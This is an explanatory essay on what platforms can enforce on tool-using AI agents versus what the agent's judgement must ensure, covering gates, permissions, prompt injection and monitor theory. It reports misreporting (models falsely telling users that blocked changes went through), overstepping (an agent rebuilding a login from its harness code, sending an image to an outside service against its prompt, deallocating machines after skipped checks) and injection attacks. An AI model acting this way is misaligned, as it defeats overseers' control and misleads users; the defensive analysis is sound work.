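# Which safety properties of AI agents a platform can enforce and which the agent's own logic must ensure

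## How an agent acts, and what can go wrong with an action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any operation that other software performs on request, such as looking up a record, moving money or running a program. A chatbot without tools produces only text, so a wrong answer usually does little harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own error, for example by making a wrong payment. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, attribute this difference to side effects. They explain that an agent takes many steps, that these steps can change things outside it, and that a minor early error can lead to a harmful action later.

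An agent runs on a platform, the software outside the agent's control that holds its credentials (the keys and passwords for other systems) and carries out its tool calls. The platform can refuse a call, confine it or reverse some of its effects. The agent's own logic, meaning the model's judgement and the prompts and code that the builders put around it, chooses which calls to make. A rule that the platform enforces holds even when the model errs, but the platform can still carry out a bad decision that breaks none of its rules.

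### One step of an agent

Picture an online shop whose support agent has three tools: `lookup_order`, `refund` and `send_email`. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken.

The model reads its context, which is all the text it receives for this step: the builder's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the customer's message and the results of earlier steps. It then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as `refund(order, amount)`. The request alone moves no money. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes a contract in which the model only emits requests, other software runs them, and the results go back into the conversation. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) describes that software as an interpreter, a deterministic program that makes the call, appends the result to the conversation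 and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply. A simple refund takes perhaps four rounds, in which the model requests a lookup, a refund and an email, and then replies.

Every request passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, so the platform can place a gate there. A gate is a component that checks each proposed tool call and allows, blocks or changes it. The gate's written rules are its policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a commercial gate that checks each request at a gateway outside the agent's code. According to InfoQ (2026), the model proposes a call, and the policy engine accepts or rejects it without the model's involvement.

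Things can go wrong at every point of the cycle. The context may contain stale records or text that an outsider planted there. The model may pick the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong arguments. Adam and colleagues mention deleted emails and overwritten configuration files as results of wrong arguments. A tool may also do more than its description covers. Their example is a file-writing tool that also sends usage data to a metrics service.

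The model may also misreport what happened. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 current models on 41 office tasks behind a gateway that blocked every attempted change. Eon sells the simulator used in the tests, so this is a vendor's benchmark. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim. Typically, the model told a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the gateway had refused it, even though in most tasks the refusal included an explicit notice that nothing had changed.

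### Who builds and runs the layers

Four layers take part in each step. The usual division of labour looks like this, with many exceptions:

| Layer | What it does for the shop | Who usually builds it | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the tool and fills in the arguments | A model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI | The model provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
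| Application | Supplies the prompts, tool definitions, refund rules and checks of this particular agent | The shop's developers or a software vendor | The shop, or the vendor on its behalf |
| Platform | Holds the credentials, applies the policy, executes and logs the calls | A cloud company or the shop's own engineers | Usually whoever built it |
| External services | Move the money and deliver the email | Payment and email companies | The same companies |

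The shop is also the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access. One firm can fill several of these roles, and two firms can share one component. For example, AWS runs the gate in its product, while its customers write the policies. If such a gate allows a refund it should have blocked, the fault may be in AWS's engine or in a policy the shop's developer wrote.

### Eighty dollars on the wrong order

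The shop's platform enforces refund limits of $200 per order and $1,000 per day. The customer with the broken lamp has two orders. Order 1041 is the $80 lamp, and order 1042 is a $95 kettle that works. She asks for a refund on the lamp. The agent calls `lookup_order`, receives both orders, and calls `refund(1042, 80)`.

The gate checks the call and allows it because the agent has permission to use the refund tool, $80 is below $200, and the day's total is well below $1,000. The payment company pays, and the agent emails the customer to confirm her refund for the lamp.

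The agent broke no platform rule. The customer may not notice a problem, since she received $80. But the shop's records now show a refund on a kettle that nobody complained about, and the lamp order still looks unrefunded, so the shop may refund her a second time. If she used different cards for the two orders, the money went to the wrong card. Granting the agent only the permissions its task needs (least privilege) would not have prevented the mistake, because an agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool.

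*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind of mistake, from a conversation on 1 August 2026 at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that the system never confirmed, and told the agent which merchant it was from. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that that order had no refund request. The customer replied that the new order was for desserts from the merchant already named. The agent acknowledged this in its text but then showed a confirmation card with the same old order on it. The customer clicked confirm, and the conversation went to a human agent without anyone having checked the dessert order. No money moved, though it easily could have with a refund tool one step away.

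A limit on amounts cannot catch such an error, but some rules check more than the amount. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a customer returned a $989.70 tablet and wanted the money on a Mastercard. The agent offered this and the customer agreed. The gate stopped the refund because the customer had paid with a gift card, and the store's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. That rule works because the payment method is a field in the order record. The lamp customer's message shows which order she meant, but neither of the shop's limits refers to that message.

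### Three questions about any action

The lamp case raises three questions that apply to any action an agent takes: did the rules allow it, can anyone undo it, and was it right?

An action conforms to the rules if the policy allows it, and this has a definite yes or no answer once the policy is fixed. Whether anyone can undo the action depends on its effect. The platform can restore stored data to an earlier version, and a new action can offset a payment (compensation), but nobody can recall an email that somebody has read. An action is semantically correct if, roughly, it did what the task required, given the facts and what the user meant. In practice, an action can have one of these properties without the others, so one is not good evidence for the rest.

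The lamp refund was allowed but wrong. Microsoft describes a similar incident, which it labels "Right authority, wrong action," in an account of its first year running Azure SRE Agent, an agent that looks after cloud systems. The agent had instructions to shut down (deallocate) virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had valid access, and the approval policy did not intercept the path it used.

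A gate can also block an action that would be right. Suppose a $240 table arrives in pieces and the shop owes the customer a full refund, but the gate blocks it because it exceeds $200. The customer should still get the $240, so the agent should pass the case to a person with authority to approve it. In a transcript in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with authority to refund up to $500 receives a justified claim for $899 and opens a ticket for a billing administrator. Sometimes the gate blocks the right action because of a coding error. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule for a refund tool with a stated limit of "$500 or less", but the code tests for amounts below 500, so the gate refuses a refund of exactly $500.

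Finally, whether an action can be undone affects how much harm a mistake does, but not whether the action was a mistake. If the payment company holds refunds in a queue until evening, an employee who spots the refund for order 1042 in the afternoon can delete it before any money moves, but the refund was still wrong. The confirmation email can't be recalled, but that isn't what makes it wrong, since the shop can't recall accurate confirmations either.

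Sadon and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how often good conduct and good work diverge. They graded each run for violations, a category that includes false claims and leaked data as well as forbidden actions, and separately for whether the model did the task. Of the answered runs, 40% contained a violation and 47% were correct. The remaining 13% broke no rule and still failed to do the job. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, and it completed the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, the fewest of any model. (Code alone graded correctness, with no human review, so the exact split deserves some caution.)

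### Code that can be tested, judgement that can only be measured

The agent's own logic has two parts that have little in common. One is the ordinary code that fetches orders, assembles the prompt and passes values between steps. The other is the model's judgement about what to do next.

The application and the model were both at fault in the Keeta conversation. The application's order resolver, a function that returns the order under discussion, kept returning the old order after the customer's correction. The model had the correction in its context but still continued with the old order. Jiang and colleagues send defects in tools, written procedures or surrounding software to the people who own those components, and use only the errors they attribute to the model as training data. They argue that training on the other defects may teach the model to compensate for bugs in those components.

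A developer can test the resolver by giving it a conversation in which the customer rejects the suggested order and checking that it stops returning that order. If the code is deterministic, the test fails every time until someone fixes the bug, and passes every time afterwards. A passing test shows that the code handles the case it covers, but not that the code is correct in every case.

Nothing comparable exists for the model's choice. The same prompt can lead to the right order in one run and the wrong one in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since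 both are predictable. Nine successes in ten give 0.64, and five in ten give 0. In the paper's tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, of which consistency is one component. The newest models are not among the 15, so the size of the gap between capability and reliability may have changed, but reliability still needs to be measured.

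Such measurement gives a company a failure rate. Jiang and colleagues, who note that no verifier can certify a whole customer-service conversation as correct, measured the rate of confirmed failures in simulated conversations. It was 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta already had in service, and 1.97% for Keeta's own smaller model after five rounds of retraining. The inspection may have missed some failures, so the true rates may be higher. The lower rate is a real improvement for customers, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle any particular refund correctly.

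Checking an agent's duties often takes both code and judgement. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out eight duties for an online retailer's refund agent. One is to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, which code can verify by comparing two numbers. Another is to claim in the final reply only what the agent's observations support, which generally takes a reader to check. A third is to use only tool arguments that come from the goal or from an earlier observation. The lamp agent met this third duty, because the number 1042 came directly from `lookup_order`.

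### The boundary depends on the product

The line between platform and application depends on the tool. For a refund tool, the shop's developers write the code and the shop's systems run it. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so the model provider is also the platform. For shell commands and file editing, Anthropic publishes the tool's format and the application executes the commands and edits.

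The line between platform and agent can also move within one product. In the first design of Azure SRE Agent, the control software, which Microsoft calls the harness, shared a machine with the credentials and with code that the model wrote. During an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens. Control software hardly counts as a platform if the agent can read and bypass it, because it is then within the agent's control. Microsoft has since moved the tools and the model's code into a separate virtual machine and kept the policy and the real credentials out of it.

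Whether a platform can enforce even the shop's $1,000 daily limit depends on the platform. Cedar, the language AWS's customers use to write basic policies, evaluates each request separately and keeps no running total. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes an extension that can add up amounts, but only within a single session, and the caller can reset the count by starting a new one. To enforce a limit across all of the day's conversations, a shop using that product has to keep the total elsewhere, in its own application or with the payment company. In the example, the shop's platform keeps the total itself.

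## Permissions and access control

Before the shop's gate compares an $80 refund with the $200 limit, the platform has to know which identity sent the request and whether that identity may use the refund tool at all. Authentication establishes the identity, and authorisation decides whether it may do what it requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, treats them separately because one can fail without the other. A thief with a stolen key defeats authentication, while a genuine agent using its own key can still lack the authority for a particular request.

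A permission lets an identity perform an operation on a resource. The shop's agent has permission to read orders, pay refunds and send email. This is delegated authority, meaning that the shop lends the agent part of its own authority. A personal assistant agent gets its authority from its user in the same way. Whoever delegates authority must decide how much to delegate.

The standard answer is the principle of least privilege, under which an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents at several levels. In the shop, this would roughly mean that the model sees only the tools for support work and can use the refund tool only at a step that calls for a refund. The platform would restrict the arguments, for instance to orders that belong to this customer, and `lookup_order` would return the order without the full card number.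 If the agent handed part of the job to a second agent that drafts emails, the second agent would get no refund tool. Shortening the list of tools is easier than adding the other restrictions, but on its own it leaves every remaining tool with its full power.

### Why a user's role is too much for an agent

Companies mostly use role-based access control, which gives everyone in a job, such as support clerk or database administrator, the permissions attached to that job. Attribute-based access control uses rules about the requester, the object, the operation and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow a refund only if the order belongs to the customer in the current conversation and arrived within the last 30 days.

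Such a rule is more precise than a role, but its reliability depends on where its facts come from. An order's owner and delivery date come from the shop's database. Suppose the rule also requires the reason for the refund to be "damaged on arrival", and the model fills in the reason. The gate then relies on the model's own statement to check the model, a weakness that Surapani and colleagues point out. Accurate facts don't solve the problem with the lamp refund either. Orders 1041 and 1042 belong to the same customer, so if both arrived this month, the rule allows a refund on either.

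Roles cause more trouble when an agent logs in as its user and inherits all of the user's permissions. A database administrator might need permission to delete tables only twice a year, but she still has it when she is making a sales chart. This is tolerable with a person, who wouldn't delete a table to make a chart. An agent making the same chart chooses its steps as it goes, and some of the text it reads may come from an outsider. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, says a single misguided prompt can lead an agent to drop a production table, change account settings, grant itself new privileges or read personal data that the task never required.

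### A ceiling on agent sessions

Snowflake's Restricted Session Scopes let an administrator set a ceiling on privileges that applies automatically whenever an agent is active in a session. Without this feature, the administrator could restrict the agent by cutting down the user's role, but the user would lose those rights too. The alternative would be to build and maintain a second set of roles for agents.

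In the company's sample rule, agents may read data, look up which objects exist and run AI functions across the whole account. They may write data and create objects only in one sandbox database. They may not activate four named roles: three administrator roles and a governance role that reveals personal data that is masked for other roles.

The ceiling can only subtract. Let *U* be what the user may do, *C* the administrator's ceiling, and *P* a further ceiling that the user can set for one session with Snowflake's own CoCo agent. The agent may then do

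*U* ∩ *C* ∩ *P*,

that is, only what all three permit. An administrator's agent can read the sales table for its chart, but its attempt to drop the table fails, although the administrator could still drop it by hand. A user who may not read the payroll table gains nothing from a ceiling that permits all reads, because payroll was never in *U*.

One weakness is that the ceiling covers only sessions that Snowflake identifies as agentic. These include sessions of its own agents and of outside agents that declare themselves at login or use a special type of account. An outside agent that logs in with a person's ordinary credentials and doesn't declare itself would presumably get that person's full role.

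The sample ceiling is also the same for every task, so the agent charting lamp sales can read almost any table its user can read. Snowflake calls the feature a first step towards boundaries that fit the task, and it is a large step for limiting writes. Many customers who tried it early began with a built-in read-only ceiling, watched what their agents did, and later wrote a more specific one, which seems a sensible order.

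### A gate that every call must pass

A ceiling on an agent's permissions does little good if requests can bypass it. Since the 1970s, security engineers have called the component that must prevent this a reference monitor. It must check every action, a property known as complete mediation. It must also be protected from tampering by the programs it controls and be small enough for people to verify.

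A language model cannot be its own reference monitor. Text in its context can change its behaviour, and nobody can check billions of parameters the way an engineer checks a few pages of code. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is therefore only advice. Microsoft learned this when somebody asked Azure SRE Agent to interpret a screenshot in an alert. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and sent the picture there. The prompt prohibited this, but the network permitted it. (It was a test image, though a customer's data could have left the same way.)

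Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the gate and find the same trade-off throughout. The closer a gate is to the model, the more information it has about the task, but the easier it is to bypass. A check at the payment company receives the shop's credential and a request to pay $80 against order 1042, but not the message about a lamp. A check beside the model could have that message, but it misses any call that reaches the payment company by another route. The survey therefore recommends several layers of gates.

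Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate designed to meet conditions of this kind. Fatmi works at the laboratory that develops it. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The gate rewrites the call in a canonical form with fixed fields: who is acting, on which system, which operation, on which resource, with which parameters, how far the effects could reach, and in what context. One agent may request to "deploy" a service to "prod" while another requests to "release" it to "production", and both requests come out identical. The gate discards the agent's explanation of why it wants the action.
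2. It computes a hash of the canonical form, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes.
3. It evaluates a function *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) of the action, the policies and the recorded state, such as the amount spent so far today. The result is permit, defer or deny. The same three inputs always give the same result. "Defer" suspends the action, for example until a person approves it.
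4. If the result is permit, the gate issues a signed permit that carries the fingerprint and can expire. The software that runs the tool must refuse any request without a matching permit.
5. If the gate crashes, times out or finds no policy, nothing runs.

The canonical form prevents an agent from getting past a policy, such as a ban on deploying to production, by choosing another word. Somebody still has to specify for the gate which words are equivalent, and Fatmi's design depends on that person missing nothing important. An agent also can't use a signed permit for an $80 refund to issue a $180 refund, because the fingerprints differ.

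Fatmi's performance figures come from the developer's own tests, with synthetic requests on a single workstation. Half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took no more than 9.61, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to produce a call. In another test, 64 parallel workers submitted the same action a million times in total, and it never ran twice. This is useful for payments, where a retry after a lost connection can easily pay the same refund again. But it would not prevent the shop's likely second payment, because `refund(1042, 80)` and a later `refund(1041, 80)` are different actions with different fingerprints.

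The figures on bypassing are harder to interpret. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past the permit check. But Fatmi also reports coverage of 99.93% in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that 0.07% of attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes this gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced on purpose. That may well be right, but complete mediation requires that no action run without a permit. An independent test would help clarify the figures.

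Fatmi states that the design does not establish whether the policies are correct, whether the tools are internally safe, or whether the model has understood the task. Faramesh would permit the lamp refund under the shop's limits every time, and keep a tamper-evident record of the decision.

Fatmi goes too far in claiming that identity and role systems by their nature cannot evaluate a specific action. A plain role cannot, but the AWS gate, which belongs to the family of systems Fatmi dismisses, does so when it compares the amount in each refund request with a limit.

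### The confused deputy

A gate can check every call, find a valid credential for each one, and still let an outsider use authority that the outsider does not have. Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. The deputy is a program whose authority someone else gets it to use for their own purpose. In the standard example, a compiler is allowed to write to a computer centre's billing file. A user who is not allowed to write to that file names it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The access check passes because the compiler has permission to write there.

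Agents are unusually easy to trick into misusing their authority because an agent may hold its operator's credentials, act for a user and read text from strangers, all in one context. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out that the job was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call and makes the payment. The service has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

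Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection, and many defences scan for text that looks malicious. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this cannot work well, because the same request may be an attack or a routine chore depending on who makes it. One of them reviewed all 45 injected tasks in two well-known test suites and constructed a situation for each in which a legitimate user might want the same thing. For example, a planted document might ask an agent to change the recipient of a recurring payment, but so might a user whose landlord has changed banks. A few of the scenarios are far-fetched, such as one in which a customer moves $30,000 in amounts under $10,000 for an innocent down payment, but the general point holds that the text of a request does not establish whether the person who made it had the authority to do so.

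*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that lets what an agent reads inform its reasoning, but allows only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent to authorise a side effect. Each grant of authority records who issued it, what it covers and when it expires, and the guard treats a grant as invalid if it comes from a web page or the output of a tool. An agent may be right to open a document that contains a valid email address, even if the user did not want to write to the person it belongs to.

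In a set of 91 attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5%. Putting the same policy in the prompt without enforcing it helped only modestly, though Qin and colleagues tested this on a different benchmark and with a different model. They accept that coarse policies block legitimate work. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, agents behind the guard completed 76% of harmless tasks, and some of the other 24% would presumably have failed without a guard. The completion rates for two rival guards were 52% and 42%.

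The outsider in these cases can also be a colleague, as Microsoft describes for an agent shared by a whole team. If the agent has one identity and one memory for everyone, a user with read-only access can act through it with an administrator's permissions, or add something to its memory that an administrator's session later relies on. Microsoft's solution is to set the available tools, memory and credentials according to the caller's role before the model starts to reason. The agent may never expand the caller's authority, though the environment may restrict it.

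A more radical solution is the object-capability approach, in which a program has no general authority to misuse. The program can act only on objects for which it has received a reference, such as one particular invoice. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this all the way from the user to the tool.

### Authority for one task

The confused deputy exposes a general gap between permitting an agent to call an API (the interface through which one program calls another) and authorising a particular call for a particular task. According to Surapani and colleagues, the access systems of the large cloud companies close only the infrastructure part of this gap. They can establish that the agent is genuine and that it may use a category of tool, but they do not record which user's task justifies the call. OAuth, the common standard for delegation on the web, has a similar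 limit. A grant such as `email.send` does not specify the recipients or the purpose, and it may remain valid after the task has ended.

With task-scoped authority, a person or a trusted program grants authority for one task, with limits that fit the task, and the grant ends when the task does. Microsoft now does this for credentials in Azure SRE Agent. The virtual machine that runs the agent's tools holds no real credentials. A tool that needs one receives a handle, a meaningless token that a proxy outside the machine exchanges for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a handle for pushing code to one repository can't be used for another.

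In the lamp refund example, a handle valid only for order 1041 would have stopped `refund(1042, 80)`. But the platform can issue that handle only after somebody establishes that the customer means 1041. If the customer picks the order from a list on the shop's website, the platform gets the order number directly from her, and the handle protects her. If the agent works out the order from her message and gets it wrong, the handle will be for the wrong order, and the gate will allow a refund on that order.

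Authority also has to stay narrow when one agent passes work to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives this a precise form. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the permitted resources, the permitted types of action, the permitted classes of data, and the combinations of actions that are off limits. When an agent with scope *S*₁ delegates to a sub-agent whose role has scope *S*₂, the sub-agent receives

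*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

When one agent delegates to another, the sub-agent gets only the permissions that both the delegating agent's scope and its own role contain, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. If the shop's agent may read orders, pay refunds and send email, and the drafting agent's role allows reading orders, sending email and editing templates, the drafting agent may read orders and send email. The platform computes this, so neither agent can alter the result, and someone who takes over the drafting agent cannot use it to pay refunds. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows along a chain of such delegations, provided that each sub-agent also inherits its predecessors' use of a shared risk budget.

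The same system lets the person who starts a session declare the task in advance, as a list of resources and types of action. To test it, Muruaga assumed that the model was already compromised and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the model's ability to resist manipulation could not affect the result. Declaring the task cut the rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and the rate of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, it also lowered agents' performance on the real task, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Muruaga was testing his own system, but the direction of the results is plausible, since a declaration narrow enough to exclude attacks will sometimes exclude a step that the task needs.

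Declaring which operations an agent may perform is the hard part, because people give agents goals, such as "triage these tickets", rather than lists of operations. If a model translates the goal into a list, its errors can end up in the permissions.

### The full disk

Siu and colleagues give an example that tests all of this. Someone asks an agent to fix a full disk. The agent has a valid right to delete the production database, perhaps because it moved a database last month and nobody revoked the right. It deletes the production database, which frees plenty of space.

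Authentication worked, and the role permitted the deletion. The agent was not a confused deputy, because an authorised user made the request and no outsider planted anything. Siu and colleagues locate the failure in the individual action. The agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given, to free space, but that goal did not authorise it to destroy live data.

The mechanisms above would have helped only if somebody had anticipated the danger. A session ceiling like Snowflake's would stop the deletion if it excluded production from the area where the agent can write. Faramesh would stop it if a policy forbade it, and would otherwise issue a signed permit. A grant for this task that covered only temporary files and old logs would also stop it, and is the best of the three because the agent could keep wider rights for when it does move databases.

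But suppose the disk is full because the production database contains years of expired login sessions, which the administrators normally purge. The agent then needs to delete those sessions, and the narrow grant blocks it. The administrators can widen the grant to cover that one table, but then the agent can delete the wrong rows. Narrow permissions limit the damage, which matters a great deal when the alternative is losing the whole database, but the agent still chooses among the actions they allow. Muruaga lists deciding "whether a single authorized action is the right one" among the things the system does not attempt.

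Under Microsoft's current rule for production, Azure SRE Agent may read without asking, needs a person's approval for every change, and cannot delete anything. This prevents the agent from deleting the database, but it also means the disk stays full until a person intervenes.

### When the platform's own settings are wrong

All these mechanisms enforce what somebody has configured, and their designers mostly take that configuration as given. Adam and colleagues assume a trusted policy that already expresses what the user wants, and Fatmi leaves policy correctness out of scope. A platform can therefore enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, as in the AWS sample that refuses a refund of exactly $500.

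Permission settings can also become outdated. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. It can then do far more than anyone approved, without any change to its code. They recommend a fresh approval whenever the set of tools changes. They also warn of unregistered agents running on an employee's key, for which an organisation can't write a sensible policy because it doesn't know they exist.

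Microsoft found two such gaps in its own enforcement after a year in production. In the first, it had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still take the same action through another channel that skipped the check. In the second, an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, and the protocol had no way to detect the change.

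Even an accurate policy on tool calls may not cover everything a tool does when it runs. For example, a file-writing tool may also report usage data. Adam and colleagues propose to analyse the tool's code before anyone calls it, list every kind of effect it could have, and reject the call if the policy forbids any of them. This analysis alone would reject too many calls, because code that can write to a file could in principle write to any file. They therefore ask tool developers to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual file path at run time, and use the same analysis to confirm that no wrapper is missing.

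The shop is exposed in the same way. Its $200 limit applies only to the `refund` tool. If a developer adds a `store_credit` tool, nobody writes a rule for it, and the gate allows any call that no rule forbids, the agent can issue any amount of credit.

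## What a check before each action can guarantee

Suppose the shop's developer adds the missing rule for store credit, so that every tool has a limit. A gate that checks each call separately can still let too much money out. The customer with the broken $240 table asks for her refund, and the gate blocks it because it exceeds $200. The agent then makes two refunds of $120, one after the other, and the gate allows both. The gate can block the second only if it keeps a record of the first.

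Many of the rules a company wants concern what the agent does over a whole run, so no single call shows whether the agent has kept them. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed, and it gives a clear answer about which rules a gate can enforce.

### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of actions that take effect in a run. In the lamp case, the trace is `lookup_order`, `refund(1042, 80)`, `send_email`. A rule about runs divides traces into those that comply and those that don't.

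A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it does so at a definite point, and no later action can undo the violation. Formally, a set *P* of permitted traces is a safety property if every trace outside *P* begins with a finite sequence of actions, called a bad prefix, that has no continuation in *P*. "Refund at most $200 per order" is a safety property because once the refunds on an order exceed $200, no later action changes that. The trace in the table breaks this rule at the second $120 refund. The term is technical and has little to do with being safe, since "never send a polite email" is also a safety property.

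A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that complies. Such a rule requires something good to happen eventually but sets no deadline. "Every customer gets an answer" is a liveness property because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives one safety property and one liveness property for a financial planner made up of several agents. The safety property is that the trading agent must not invest before another agent has calculated the risk, and the liveness property is that every user request must eventually get a response.

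Many rules combine a part that a check before each action can enforce with a part that it can't. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. One of its rules is that each change to an event must be directly followed by an email to every attendee. If the agent does something else first, that action breaks the rule and appears in the trace. But if the agent stops after the change, the trace contains no forbidden action. Somebody can notice afterwards that the emails are missing, but a gate acts only when the agent proposes a call, so it can't make an agent that has stopped send them.

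### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except stop it. The result covers firewalls, operating-system kernels and reference monitors.

Schneider argues that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has three limits. It observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself. It has no information about future steps, so it can't let a run break the rule for a while and rely on later steps to make up for it. And it has to stop a bad run after finitely many steps. Not every safety property can be enforced this way, however. A monitor is itself a program, so later researchers added the condition that a computer must be able to recognise the bad prefixes, meaning the partial runs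 that have already broken the rule.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message.

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "No user waits forever" has no bad prefixes, but "no user waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" does, because it is violated as soon as the time runs out. The shop could, for example, promise an answer within 24 hours. This would make a missed deadline detectable, but a gate still couldn't prevent it, because blocking actions doesn't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the events that a monitor can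 prevent from those that it can only observe. The shop's deadline would be useful mainly as an alarm that brings in an employee.

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave monitors more power. An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that such monitors can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except the degenerate one that nothing satisfies, as well as some liveness properties and some mixtures of the two. The extra power comes from holding an action back until the monitor can determine whether the rest of the run will make it acceptable.

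The same paper sets out two requirements for a good monitor. It must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through complies with the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a compliant run unchanged. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from wanting both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that refuses every refund will never exceed a refund limit.

### The exact boundary for an agent's gate

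The preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that call tools. In Ray's model, a gate must decide on each action before it takes effect, because a payment or an email may be impossible to take back. The gate receives the proposed action, the history of actions that have taken effect, and answers to a fixed list, Π, of yes-or-no questions about the proposed action. It can allow, block or replace the action. For the main theorem, Ray assumes that the answers to the questions in Π are always right.

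The gate is sound if the resulting trace never contains a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if a compliant series of proposals goes through unchanged at every step. A transparent gate therefore cannot hold back an action in such a series to wait for the next one.

Let Good(*P*) be the set of finite traces that have not gone bad. For any policy *P* that permits at least something, Ray proves:

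*P* is enforceable ⟺ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

RA[*T*; Π] stands for everything that a machine can recognise if it has a finite number of states, a few memory slots for data such as an account number, and a counter for each key, for instance one per recipient. *T* fixes which tests the machine may perform on these, and the machine can also consult the answers in Π. If the gate may be any program, the second condition becomes that a program with access to Π can decide whether a finite trace is still good.

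Half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recogniser for Good(*P*) alongside the agent and blocks exactly the proposed actions that would make the trace bad.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose *P* is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace *x* has no bad prefix, so at every point the actions so far could still begin a permitted trace. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one at a time. The gate has to allow each of them, because blocking it would disturb a run that could still comply. It therefore allows all of *x*, which the policy forbids. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor substitute actions solve this problem.

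For rules inside the boundary, the guarantee is much stronger than almost any claim about a language model's behaviour. It holds for every possible series of proposals, even if the model makes mistakes, is controlled by an attacker, or tries every way to split $240.

The theorem leaves out what happens after a refusal. Ray treats a blocked action as if nothing had occurred, but a real agent reads the refusal and does something else. It may tell the customer that the money is on its way, as some models did in Sadon and colleagues' office tasks. The refund limit still holds, but the customer has been misled.

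### A cap, a revocation and a question of meaning

Ray applies the theorem to an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. The assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, pay any one recipient more than a set amount per day, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

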